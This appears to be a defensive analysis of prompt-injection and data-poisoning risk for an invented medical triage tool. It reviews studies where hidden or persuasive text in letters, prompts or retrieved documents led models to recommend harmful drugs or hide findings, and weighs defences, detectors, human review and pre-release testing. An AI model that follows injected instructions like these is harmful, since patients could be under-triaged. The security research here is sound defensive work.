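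In a separate experiment, Yang, Jin and colleagues trained models on harmful answers. After this training, GPT-4o recommended the dangerous drug combination for 60.2% of notes, yet it scored 80.2% on a set of medical exam questions, against 80.8% for a version trained on clean answers. On another question set it scored 61.2%, against 67.7% for the clean version, a larger gap than the paper's phrase "the same level" suggests. This attack is data poisoning rather than prompt injection, but it shows that a good exam score is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model.

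Rephrasing the input with GPT-4o lowered the success rate of hidden-instruction attacks by an average of 33% on GPT-4o itself but only 6% on Llama-3.3 70B. GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate when asked to tell manipulated answers from clean ones. Random guessing should do far better on a two-way choice, so GPT-4 probably called almost every manipulated answer clean.

One reviewer considered several of the models outdated, according to Nature Communications' *Peer Review File*. The researchers responded by adding GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B, which were no more resistant than the older models, but both of these have also long since had successors.

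The other objection was that contradictory instructions in a prompt are merely confusing and are not an adversarial attack. The researchers replied that users of a customised chatbot cannot see its prompt, so a malicious developer could deceive them. The reviewer accepted this but still called the setting "somewhat artificial" and asked for a less alarmist abstract.

The researchers' reply is convincing for chatbots from an unknown developer, but the objection still limits what the study can show about letters. Developers train models to obey the hidden prompt, so a model that follows a malicious instruction there is doing what it was trained to do. The same instruction should have less authority in a referral letter, so the high rates in this study probably overstate how often it would work there.

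### Text added to the user's message

A malicious browser extension could alter a patient's message before it reaches a medical chatbot. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in December 2025, tested the effect of such alterations in simulated dialogues. The researchers ran 12 scenarios three times each on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, with and without injected text, for a total of 216 dialogues.

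The injected text appeared in the user's message at the third of six turns, and the researchers checked whether the model's recommendation at the fourth turn was unsafe. In some scenarios, the text used details of the patient's case to make red ginseng or an opioid seem appropriate. For the most dangerous treatments, it cited fabricated research or guidelines.

The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%), while 4 of the 108 control dialogues produced an unsafe recommendation. It succeeded in every dialogue with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. It failed in 6 of the 36 dialogues with Claude 3 Haiku, including all three that aimed to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. At the sixth turn, the manipulated recommendation was still present in 75 of the 108 dialogues.

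The results by level of harm seem to contain a labelling error. The scenario table lists five extremely harmful scenarios and four highly harmful ones, which makes 45 and 36 dialogues with three models and three runs each. The results reverse these totals, with 33 successes in 36 extremely harmful dialogues (91.7%) and 42 in 45 highly harmful ones (93.3%). Swapping the labels would make the results match the table. The error hardly affects the conclusion, but the abstract's figure of 91.7% for extreme harm should probably be 93.3%.

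In October 2025, the researchers tested a refined attack on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, using only the thalidomide scenario. Code in the browser added hidden text to the user's first message. The models recommended thalidomide in 14 of 15 attack runs and in none of the 15 control runs. In the one failed attack, Claude initially used the injected content, then corrected itself. This is good evidence that flagship models of 2025 were vulnerable, but 15 runs of one scenario cannot show how often attacks would work in general.

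The closest equivalent in the invented tool is the message the patient types on a phone. A letter reaches the model as a separate document, which the provider can mark as untrusted. No clinician reviewed the advice of the chatbots in the study either, whereas the tool's nurse sees the patient.

### Poisoned text among retrieved documents

Of the four studies, only MPIB tested injection through documents. It contains 9,697 items, most of them harmless or borderline questions, with 644 direct and 582 indirect attacks. The direct attacks are medical exam questions with added instructions. The indirect attacks pair a question about research findings with genuine evidence and a poisoned passage. Some poisoned passages cite invented studies, present outdated advice as new, or describe life-threatening symptoms as non-urgent.

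The model always received the poisoned passage, so the benchmark does not measure whether a search would have found it. The benchmark is therefore less realistic for a large document store, but it fits referral letters well because the invented tool reads every letter it receives.

The researchers tested 13 open models, six of them specialised in medicine. Without defences, indirect attacks succeeded in 53.1% to 92.2% of cases, depending on the model, and produced severely harmful answers in 1.6% to 64.1%. The table shows the results for five models.

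| Model | Direct: attack success | Direct: severe harm | Indirect: attack success | Indirect: severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded equally often against Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but they produced one severely harmful answer from Qwen and 24 from Llama. A provider who compared only attack success rates would miss this difference.

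The lower rates of severe harm from injection through documents could reflect the topics tested rather than a safer channel. The direct attacks concerned emergencies and medication, while the indirect ones mostly concerned research evidence and guidelines. Bad advice about whether home visits help patients keep taking their tuberculosis medicine is less likely to kill someone immediately than bad advice about a poisoning. To isolate the effect of the channel, a tester would have to deliver the same false instruction about the same patient both directly and through a document.

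### How reliable the benchmark's rates are

Although the benchmark is large, each model's rates in the test come from only 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks. The result of one indirect attack changes a rate by 1.6 percentage points. The lowest severe-harm rate reflects a single severely harmful answer, and the upper limit of its Wilson interval is about 8%.

The scoring is a bigger problem. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, judged the severity of each answer, and the software could not read the format of 27% of its judgments. Lee and colleagues counted those answers as unsafe, which is cautious but can make a model look far more dangerous than the evidence shows.

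MMed-Llama-3-8B had the highest rates of attack success (92.2%) and severe harm (64.1%) under indirect attack. An alternative calculation in the appendix gives 50.0% and 21.9%. Each rate falls by exactly 27 of the 64 answers, so 27 judgments were apparently unreadable. Of the other 37 answers, 14 (38%) were judged severely harmful. Even if all 37 readable judgments were correct, the true rate of severe harm across the 64 answers could be anywhere from 22% to 64%.

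Some results for direct attacks are even less certain. Meditron-7B has a severe-harm rate of 98.5%, but by the same arithmetic only 8 of its 67 judgments were readable, and 7 of those were of severe harm.

Other judges gave very different rates of severe harm. For direct attacks on Llama-3.1-70B, the main judge found severe harm in 71.9% of the answers it could rate, Qwen-2.5-32B found it in 20.9%, and Mixtral-8x7B found none. Mixtral found no severe harm for 10 of the 13 models. Llama-3.1-70B, when used as a judge, ranked the models similarly to the main judge, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the rates. However, the ranking for severe harm under indirect attack was much less stable with Qwen-2.5-32B as judge.

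Two physicians rated 300 answers and agreed on whether the harm was severe in 97.3% of them. This shows that people can apply the scale consistently, but not that the automatic judge agrees with them, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

The paper's direct attacks covered only two kinds of scenario, with 600 items on emergency triage and 44 on medication. Its claim that triage was consistently among the most vulnerable scenarios under direct attack therefore means little. None of the 582 indirect attacks concerned triage. The triage items came from exam questions about what to do in an emergency, and did not require the model to choose a triage level from 1 to 5.

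### Defences in the benchmark

Lee and colleagues tested four defences:

- hardening, which tells the model to give its system instructions priority over retrieved text;
- an input guard, in which a small model removes malicious commands from the user's question;
- a context sanitiser, in which a small model neutralises instructions in retrieved documents;
- a combination of the input guard and the sanitiser.

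The input guard lowered the rate of severe harm from direct attacks for all 13 models, but never below 50.7%. The sanitiser lowered the rate of severe harm from indirect attacks for eight models, made no difference for three and raised it for two. Hardening reduced MedGemma-27B's rate of severe harm from indirect attacks from 26.6% to 10.9%, but raised the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 57.8% to 75.0%.

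A filter can fail by removing the wrong text. In 14 cases, Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe answer without a defence and a harmful one with the input guard, because the guard had deleted the clinical details and left the injected instruction. In the invented tool, the same error could delete the mention of the narrowed coronary artery from the letter about the man with the tight chest and leave the instruction to rate him as routine.

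Defences can also make a model refuse harmless questions. The combined defence reduced severe harm from indirect attacks on Meditron-70B from 53.1% to 37.5%, but the share of harmless questions the model refused rose from 16.0% to 33.6%.

Attack success and severe harm sometimes move in opposite directions. With the input guard, the direct attack success rate for Qwen-2.5-32B rose from 79.1% to 83.6%, while severe harm fell from 68.7% to 53.7%. A provider who looked only at attack success would reject a defence that may prevent the worst outcomes. These defences used a small model and were not meant for clinical use, so the results do not show the best that a provider could achieve.

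### What the studies support for a triage tool

The table compares the four designs with a test that would inject text into a letter and measure the change in the triage level the invented tool assigns.

| Study | Location of injected text | Outcome | Comparison without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusmann and colleagues | Prompt or image | Missed lesion | Same images |
| Yang, Jin and colleagues | Tool's hidden prompt | Changed medical advice | Same notes |
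| *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* | User's message | Unsafe recommendation | Same scenarios |
| Lee and colleagues | User's message or retrieved document | Severity of the answer | None reported for the same attacked questions |

Across these studies, injection attacks succeeded in several kinds of medical task and against models from different developers, so neither medical content nor a well-known model can be assumed to protect a tool. A provider therefore has good reason to treat injection through letters as a foreseeable risk and test for it.

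The studies do not establish how often an attack hidden in a letter would succeed. Only one used documents, and it does not report how often the model gave harmful answers to the same questions without the poisoned passage, so some of its "successful attacks" may be ordinary errors. The others include this comparison, but they put the attack text in an image or where a model is more likely to treat it as an instruction.

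Letters might be harder to exploit, because the model also reads a protocol that contradicts the injected instruction, and the provider can tell the model to treat letters only as evidence. But an injected triage level doesn't look dangerous the way a notorious drug does, and that visible danger seems to have helped protect against the attack in the thalidomide scenario. In the dialogue study, attacks that promoted red ginseng, a mostly harmless-looking product, succeeded in all 45 runs.

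### Newer models and the missing triage experiment

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues ran a small additional test on newer models. Indirect attacks, which place instructions in documents, produced no severely harmful answers from GPT-5.5, although 40.6% of the attacks still counted as successful. When the attack was in the user's message, 62.7% of its answers were severely harmful, close to the 65.7% for the much older Qwen-2.5-72B. On this benchmark, GPT-5.5 seems much safer than the older model against indirect attacks, but not against direct ones.

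GPT-5.5 refused to answer in 81.2% of the indirect cases. Given the 40.6% success rate, the judge must have classified at least 14 of the 64 answers as both a refusal and a successful attack. The result may therefore reflect confusion in the scoring as well as misleading refusals. In triage, a refusal could be safe if the case went straight to a nurse, but anyone able to trigger refusals could also make the tool useless during a busy shift.

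Other studies have tested models with new kinds of material. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026) used deceptive text and images in surgical video. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) placed instructions in clinical notes and images to make the model hide a diagnosis or promote a drug.

No published experiment yet seems to have injected text into incoming documents and measured the resulting triage downgrades. Such an experiment could use material and measures from triage studies that did not involve an attacker. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* compared 23 models' judgments of referral urgency, and *ELICITED* (2026) measured the number of levels by which models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, under-triaged emergency patients.

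The measure in *ELICITED* is the share of cases in which the model's level is at least $r$ levels less urgent than the recorded one. An injection study could replace the recorded level with the level the tool gives to the unaltered letter:

$$D^{(r)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_{i1} - y_{i0} \geq r]$$

Here $y_{i0}$ is the level for the original letter and $y_{i1}$ is the level after injection. In the example of 100 altered letters, $D^{(1)}$ is 40% and $D^{(2)}$ is 10%. The study would also need a version of each letter with a harmless sentence added, because Aljohani and colleagues found that even neutral phrases can change a model's triage level. If harmless sentences caused downgrades in 15 of the 100 letters, much of the 40% success rate could be ordinary instability.

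## Defences and how far they hold

Without a triage experiment, a provider has to choose defences using evidence from related tasks. Article 15(5) doesn't define its five verbs: prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for. In the invented tool, preventing an attack would mean keeping an instruction in a letter from affecting the model, and detecting would mean identifying it. Responding would mean looking after the patient whose letter triggered the alert, resolving would mean removing the cause, and controlling would mean limiting the harm from an attack that nobody noticed.

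### Preventing a letter from giving orders

The easiest measures to add are a warning in the prompt that the letter may contain instructions the model should ignore, and markers around the letter. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested these and other defences on 591 medical exam questions. They added to each case a passage that argued for a wrong answer, in eight versions. Two versions contained an instruction to the model, and the other six used persuasion, such as a note attributing the wrong answer to a team of specialists. The table shows how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's answer.

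| Defence | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| Warning in the prompt | 20.1% | 51.0% |
| Markers around the record | 30.3% | 53.6% |
| Model trained to resist injection (Meta-SecAlign) | Not tested | 48.9% |
| Filter that flags the record (PromptGuard 2) | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| Filter that removes injected text (PromptArmor) | 14.3% | 17.7% |
| Sakib and colleagues' check against the patient's findings | 4.1% | 5.6% |

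Asking several models to discuss the case did not reliably help either. In one such system, the attack succeeded in 26.8% of cases with Qwen and 60.9% with Llama. Every model read the same injected passage, so most tended to make the same mistake.

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, using many examples in which a document contains a command and the model must follow only the trusted part of the prompt. This can work well against ordinary commands. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) reports that its training method raised the average share of direct injections that Llama3-8B resisted from 18.8% to 94.9%.

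Meta-SecAlign, which also uses this kind of training, barely helped on the medical cases. Without an attack, it answered only 76.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for ordinary Llama. The weak protection would fit the claim in the title of *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), because a fake specialist's note doesn't look like a command. More simply, the model may correctly treat the note as information rather than an instruction and still rely on it. Such notes are closer to false information than to injection, but the provider of a triage tool has to deal with both.

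Separation is a defence built into the design of the software. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a pattern in which a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while a privileged model can use tools but never reads that text. In the invented tool, the quarantined model could read the letter and the privileged model could set the triage level.

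If the quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text, writes a free-text summary, the summary can carry the attacker's instruction or repeat a false claim. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which the plain two-model pattern fails because the quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply, which the agent then sends to the attacker. Strict separation would prevent this, but *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that the privileged model then cannot use information that appears only in the untrusted text, such as the narrowed coronary artery in the triage example.

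*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the quarantined model may pass on only restricted types of data, such as a whole number or a choice from a fixed list. In the invented tool, this model could fill in a form with "yes", "no" or "not stated" for known heart disease, diabetes and blood-thinning drugs. An injected instruction could still make it choose the wrong option, but no sentence from the letter would reach the model that sets the level. However, the form would omit anything its designers did not anticipate, such as a doctor's remark that she has never seen this patient look so grey.

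Restricting the tool's final output gives much less protection, because the tool already returns a number from 1 to 5 and the attacker wants a 4, which is a valid answer.

### Detecting tampering in the file or the text

Software can detect hidden text by comparing the words in a file with the words visible on the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that first looks for passages resembling known instructions to language models. It then renders that part of the page as an image, runs character recognition on it and reports any words that are in the file but not in the image. This works regardless of how the attacker hid the text.

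Among 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, the tool raised three false alarms, all because character recognition had failed. It found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one. However, Murray had located most of those documents by searching the web for typical attack phrases, and the tool's own list contains similar phrases. The result is therefore good evidence that the comparison with the page works, but weak evidence that the tool would notice an unfamiliar sentence about urgency. A provider could compare every word on every page instead, but this would raise more false alarms. The tool took about 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, and 44 seconds per document on a set of mostly short CVs.

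False alarms matter because attacks are rare, and staff who kept finding nothing would soon stop checking carefully. Suppose the hospital using the invented tool receives 20,000 letters a year, and attackers have altered five of them. At Murray's false alarm rate, about 18 harmless letters would trigger an alarm. Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector flagged 4% of harmless files. At that rate, there would be about 800 false alarms, or 160 for every altered letter. The rate for ordinary letters would probably be lower, because their harmless files included some designed to look like attacks.

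Comparing the file's text with the visible page does not detect an instruction in ordinary black type. It also does not work if the letter is a scan without a text layer. A provider could discard the file's text and give the model only the text that character recognition reads from the page. This would remove most hidden text, but it would expose every letter to recognition errors, such as reading 15 g of paracetamol as 1.5 g.

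Filters look for suspicious wording in both visible and hidden text. PromptArmor was the best existing defence in the table, but it flagged none of the attack texts in two other medical benchmarks, because those texts use persuasion rather than instructions.

Sakib and colleagues check the content of the record instead of looking for an attack. A small model labels each sentence as an observation, such as a symptom or test result, or an interpretation, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. If an interpretation supports the system's answer, another model checks all the interpretations against the observations and its own medical knowledge. The software deletes those that fail, and the system answers again. The idea came from the finding that models that had followed an injected passage rejected the same passage in 84–89% of cases when asked to check it separately.

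The check costs about $2 per 1,000 records, but it removes some useful information. In one test, adding correct notes from a specialist raised accuracy from 89% to 98%, but the check removed some of those notes and accuracy fell to 93%. In triage, it might delete a referring doctor's justified concern because the letter doesn't list findings that explain it. The check also treats all observations as true, so a forged troponin result would pass.

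With this check, an attacker who rewrote the passage up to five times after seeing the system's answers still succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without it. Attacks that adapt to a defence have defeated many published defences. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) compared defences in *MINE* and found that only their own stayed usable against a fully adaptive attacker.

### Reading the model's internal state

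If an attack makes a model leave something out, the answer may contain nothing suspicious. *What the model knows but does not say*, by Hauke and colleagues (November 2026), examined the long lists of numbers that represent a language model's internal state as it processes text. The researchers used a second model, called a verbaliser, to describe these numbers in words. A third model judged whether the description showed signs of manipulation, and separately judged the answer. This third model was not given the original input, so the injected text could not influence it directly.

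The researchers ran Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, on 50 hospital discharge letters and on 19 medical images from Clusmann and colleagues' study. One attack hid the patient's findings by making the model write a short, reassuring summary. The other made the model recommend nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, as if this were neutral advice. Each attack was written as either fake hospital guidance or a fake system message, which imitated the markers that separate the parts of a prompt. The table shows how many attacks the judge detected.

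| Attack | Input | Disguise | Detected from internal state | Detected from answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide findings | Letters | Hospital guidance | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Hide findings | Letters | System message | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Hide findings | Images | Hospital guidance | 18 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| Hide findings | Images | System message | 15 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
| Promote a drug | Letters | Hospital guidance | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
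| Promote a drug | Letters | System message | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Promote a drug | Images | Hospital guidance | 18 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Promote a drug | Images | System message | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

On inputs without an attack, the judge raised at most two false alarms in 50 letters and one in 19 images, whichever text it read.

Both methods failed when a fake system message in a letter promoted the drug. This version of the drug attack was also the most effective, since the model recommended nifedipine in all 50 answers. Fake hospital guidance was easier to detect partly because the model often mentioned it. Thirty of the 50 answers cited a prescribing note, including 11 of the 12 that the judge flagged.

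The researchers repeated the letter tests on Llama-3.3-70B. The internal state revealed 49 and 50 of the 50 attacks that hid findings, but only 17 and 6 of those that promoted the drug. In the drug task, the judge also flagged 6 of the 50 letters that contained no attack. At that rate, the hospital with 20,000 letters would get 2,400 false alarms a year, although a sample of 50 is too small for a precise rate.

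A triage downgrade may resemble the attack that hid findings, because in both cases the model has to disregard a reason for concern. But the invented tool writes only a number and a short reason, which gives the verbaliser less to describe. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, which a provider that rents a commercial model usually lacks, and it needs an extra run of the model and a separate description for every piece of the answer. Hauke and colleagues cite a classifier that reads the internal state directly and needs less computation, with average rates of 0.5% for false alarms and 1.4% for missed injections, but it needs new training data for new types of attack. They told their judge which kinds of manipulation to look for, and did not test attacks designed to evade it.

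### Responding to an alarm and removing the cause

When a detector flags a letter, the software still has to handle the patient's case. PromptGuard 2 leaves a flagged record without an answer, while PromptArmor deletes the suspicious text and lets the system continue. Deletion is more convenient, but staff may never learn that somebody tried to manipulate the tool. The invented tool would do better to treat the case like any other without a level, by putting it at the top of the list, and tell the nurse why. The weakness is that anyone who can trigger the alarm can move a patient to the top.

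To resolve the problem, the hospital has to find out how the text got in. If it came from a letter, the hospital should warn the practice that sent it and keep the instruction out of the patient's record. If somebody altered the chest-pain protocol, the hospital has to restore the last approved version and re-triage everyone still waiting whose triage level depended on the altered one. It can do this only if the tool records which protocol version and which extracted text it used for each patient. Those records take up storage and contain health data that the hospital has to protect.

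### Controlling what an unnoticed attack can do

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) compared two versions of an application in which AI agents write hospital reports, some of which state whether the patient has Covid-19. In the original version, one agent had access to all the data and tools. The new version divided the work among several agents, each with only the data and tools it needed. It also built the prompts on the server, filtered out requests that contained known attack wording and blocked tool calls that were not on an approved list. Kearns ran 500 attacks on five small commercial models, using invented patient records.

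| Attack | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All instructions in retrieved records | 31.0% | 10.0% |
| All instructions in free-text patient fields | 42.0% | 25.0% |
| Goals outside the report, such as disclosing data or misusing tools | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Changing the Covid-19 result through retrieved records | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Changing the Covid-19 result through free-text fields | 76.7% | 73.3% |

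The new design stopped almost all attacks that needed a forbidden tool or another patient's data. An attack that changes the diagnosis needs neither, because writing a diagnosis is the agent's job, and the redesign did little to stop such attacks when the instruction was in a free-text field. The invented tool cannot call other tools and returns no data about other patients, so this kind of attack is its main risk.

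The filter rejected only 2 of the 20 free-text attacks before they reached the model. It accounts for at most 6 of the 43 attacks that succeeded against the original version but failed against the new one. The list of permitted tools accounts for another 6. The rest cannot be attributed to a particular measure. Two instructions written as doctors' notes worked on all five models in both versions.

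Kearns suggests that the redesign helped more against attacks in retrieved records because the records' content now reached the report-writing agent only through another agent's structured output, while free-text fields reached it directly. If this is right, it supports using a reading model that fills in a form, but the study did not log enough to confirm it.

The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%, but each report took 5 to 72 seconds longer. The security results are less certain than they appear in the table, because Kearns scored all the attacks alone, ran each only once per model and version, and grouped them by goal after seeing the results.

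Kearns also proposes letting values from trusted software overwrite whatever the model has written, but did not test this. A triage tool could apply the same principle through fixed clinical rules. For example, ordinary software could read the oxygen saturation from the monitor and set the triage level to at least 2 if it is below 92%, whatever the model answers. An injected instruction could not change this rule, provided the reading doesn't come from the letter. But the rule protects only patients with an abnormal reading, and somebody having a heart attack may have normal oxygen levels. It can also raise the level of a healthy patient whose cold fingers have caused a falsely low reading.

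### A letter that can only raise the level

A fixed rule can also restrict how a letter affects the result. The invented tool would run the model twice. The first run uses the vital signs, the patient's own account and the hospital protocol, and gives a baseline level $L_0$. The second run adds the letter and gives $L_1$. Ordinary software then takes the more urgent of the two, which is the lower number:

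$$L = \min(L_0, L_1)$$

The final level can never be less urgent than the baseline, whatever the letter contains. The runs have to be separate because, if there were only one and the prompt merely told the model not to let the letter lower the level, an injected instruction might override that rule too.

Suppose the message from the 61-year-old man with the tight chest doesn't mention his heart disease, and the baseline for his symptoms alone is level 3.

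| Case | Baseline | With letter | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine letter mentions his heart disease | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered letter instructs the model to rate him as routine | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Same altered letter, but he mentions the heart disease himself | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Another patient has a sprained ankle, and the letter instructs level 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With the altered letter, the rule blocks the fall to level 4, but the man still ends up at level 3 instead of 2 because the instruction has stopped the model from using his heart disease as a reason to move him up to level 2. An attacker could get the same result by deleting the line about the disease or preventing the letter from arriving. The hospital can reduce this risk by asking every patient with chest pain about heart disease, so the information doesn't depend on the letter. That takes extra time, and it fails if the patient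 is confused or has never been told of the disease.

The rule does not prevent deliberate over-triage. A practice that wanted its patients seen sooner could add an instruction to its letter template. If the hospital normally rates 45 patients a day as urgent and this adds 20 more, a patient with a real heart attack competes with 64 other urgent cases instead of 44. Goh and colleagues recommend limiting the number of requests from each source, which would help against thousands of automated messages, but these 20 letters are about real patients. The provider could instead require the nurse to confirm any increase of more than one urgency level, and monitor how often each sender's letters raise the level.

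The raise-only rule also increases over-triage, because honest letters often contain good reasons for less urgency, such as a normal heart test from that morning. In the earlier example of 1,000 test cases, the tool missed 16 of 200 urgent patients and over-triaged 40 of the 800 others. If the letters had correctly moved 30 non-urgent patients out of the urgent group and wrongly moved 4 urgent patients out of it, the rule would reduce misses from 16 to 12 but increase over-triage from 40 to 70. The tool would then rate 258 patients as urgent instead of 224, an increase of 15%.

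Random variation adds to this, because the rule keeps accidental increases and discards accidental decreases. If the tool applied the rule to each document separately, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly raising the level, a patient with five documents would have about a 23% chance of a wrong increase. The provider could reduce this by running the model once on all the documents together, but then one malicious document could affect how the model reads the others.

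The baseline also has to be trustworthy. A poisoned protocol or an altered patient message would affect both runs, so the rule protects only against attacks in the letter. No published study seems to have tested such a rule in triage.

### What a human reviewer can notice

The invented tool leaves the decision to a nurse, but that may not be a sufficient safeguard. Goh and colleagues call human review of high-impact actions the "final and most critical layer" of protection. Hauke and colleagues provide some evidence on how well such review works. They asked two physicians, a second-year resident and a board-certified specialist, to look for manipulation in 234 of Gemma's answers. Both received the same instructions as the automated judge, including a description of the kinds of manipulation.

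Reviewers flagged almost none of the answers that hid findings, because the summaries were fluent and reassuring and contained nothing to object to. When the attack promoted a drug through an image, they flagged far more, on average 87% of the answers after fake hospital guidance and 74% after a fake system message. Reviewers can therefore catch manipulations that add something odd to an answer, but rarely those that only remove information.

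The two physicians agreed with each other on 93.6% of the answers, but with the automated judge on only about 82%. Hauke and colleagues attribute the low kappa between physicians and judge (0.26 and 0.36) mainly to the small number of flagged answers. That explanation is not fully convincing, because the physicians reached a kappa of 0.78 with each other on the same answers. The judge probably missed some signs that the physicians noticed, so the figures for detecting drug attacks from the answer may be too low.

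The physicians read only the output and did not see the original input or the patient. A nurse, by contrast, can see that a man is pale and sweating, and can open the letter. But the physicians knew what to look for and had longer answers to examine, while a nurse on a busy shift gets a number and one short reason. The study therefore gives strong reason to doubt that approving the tool's output is enough, but it doesn't show how often a nurse who examines the patient would catch the error.

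Review would be more useful if it gave the nurse information that the attacker does not control. The nurse could choose a level before seeing the tool's answer, although this would take up much of the time the tool saves. Under the raise-only rule, the hospital could reserve this step for patients whose letter pointed to a less urgent level than the baseline, which would be at least 34 of the 1,000 test patients. It would also include the man with the tight chest, whose altered letter pointed to level 4 when his baseline was 3. However, an attacker who guessed the baseline could ask for level 3 and avoid the check.

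## Testing that is feasible before deployment

Nobody has measured how well the raise-only rule, or most of the other defences, works on triage letters. The provider of the invented tool would have to measure this itself before selling it. The stages below run roughly from cheap to expensive, so that a provider can fix obvious faults before paying for skilled attackers or a hospital trial.

### The attacker and the release rule

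The provider first writes down what the attacker can change and see, how often they can try, and what they want. Lee and colleagues did this in a few lines for their benchmark. Their attacker can alter the user's message or a retrieved document, but not the system prompt, the model or its settings. For the invented tool, one attacker might be an intruder at an outside practice who wants an urgent patient downgraded. The intruder can alter only one letter and never sees the level the tool returns. Another attacker might be a practice that wants its own patients seen sooner. It sends letters every week and hears from its patients how long they waited, so it can learn which wording works.

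Any provider can complete this stage, which takes a few days of discussion with hospital staff. It doesn't show whether an attack would succeed, and a wrong assumption affects every later result. For example, if the provider assumes that outsiders can't reach the protocol store, none of its tests will include an altered protocol.

The provider should also set its release rule now, stating which results would stop it from selling the tool. Suppose the rule allows at most six downgrades when testers attack the letters of 300 urgent patients. A version with a true downgrade rate of 4% would pass by luck about 4% of the time. If the provider tested ten such versions, the chance that at least one passed would be about 35%, even with new letters for each test. The rule should therefore limit how many versions the provider may test, or become stricter with each retest. It should also limit how many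 ordinary cases the tool may hand back to the nurse.

### The whole tool, with real files

Lee and colleagues gave the poisoned passages directly to the model, and they state that they did not test the security of a complete system. The provider needs to test the complete system, because the software around the model can weaken or strengthen an attack.

Suppose the example tool reads letters from the page image, and hidden text survives this step in 5 of 100 altered letters. If the model downgrades 40% of the patients whose letters still contain the text, the downgrade rate for the whole tool is 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, while a test of the model alone would give 40%. Testing the model alone can also understate the risk. Testers who paste an attack into a prompt with the letter correctly placed between markers would miss a bug that puts the last page of a long letter after the closing marker.

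The test files should match what the hospital receives: PDFs with a text layer, scans without one, scans with an invisible text layer added by someone else's software, photographs, faxes and word-processor files. For each file, the provider should save the extracted text, any changes a filter made, the model's full input, the level the model chose and the final level after any fixed rules were applied. A tester who sees a downgrade needs these records to tell which part failed.

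Testing at this stage shows whether an attacker's text reaches the model's input and, if it doesn't, which defence stopped it. It can't cover file types omitted from the tests or an untested scanner at another hospital. A small provider can manage this testing because it needs only a copy of the live software and a folder of sample letters. Real letters contain health data, but for this purpose the provider can put invented patients into the templates that local practices use.

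### Paired letters and a fixed set of attacks

The provider can now run the paired test with attacks. Testers prepare three versions of each letter: the original, one with a harmless added sentence, and one with an attack. The harmless version measures how often the output changes without an attack. Suppose testers do this for 300 urgent patients, using a different attack wording for each, and the attacks cause six downgrades. The rate is 6/300 = 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%.

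Suppose the provider then repairs the tool, repeats the test with 300 new patients and sees no downgrades. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of seeing no downgrades in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With $n$ = 300, the bound is about 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, a provider would need about 3,000 trials without a downgrade.

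The trials also have to be independent. If the testers had used only ten wordings, each on 30 patients, the 300 results would contain plenty of information about patients but little about wordings. Even if all ten wordings failed on every patient, as many as 26% of similar wordings might still work, according to the exact formula with $n$ = 10. (The approximation gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

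A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun, so it suits comparisons between two versions of the tool. Any provider that can obtain 300 urgent cases can run this test. But the result applies only to attacks like those in the set, and developers may gradually tune the tool to pass it.

### Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

An attacker who wants to disrupt the hospital may not care which patient the tool downgrades. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is:

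$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. A provider who has seen no downgrades in 300 trials can't rule out this attack, because the upper bound on the success rate is also about 1%. This calculation overstates the risk if the attacker sends the same letter 100 times to a tool that always gives the same answer, and understates it if the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed.

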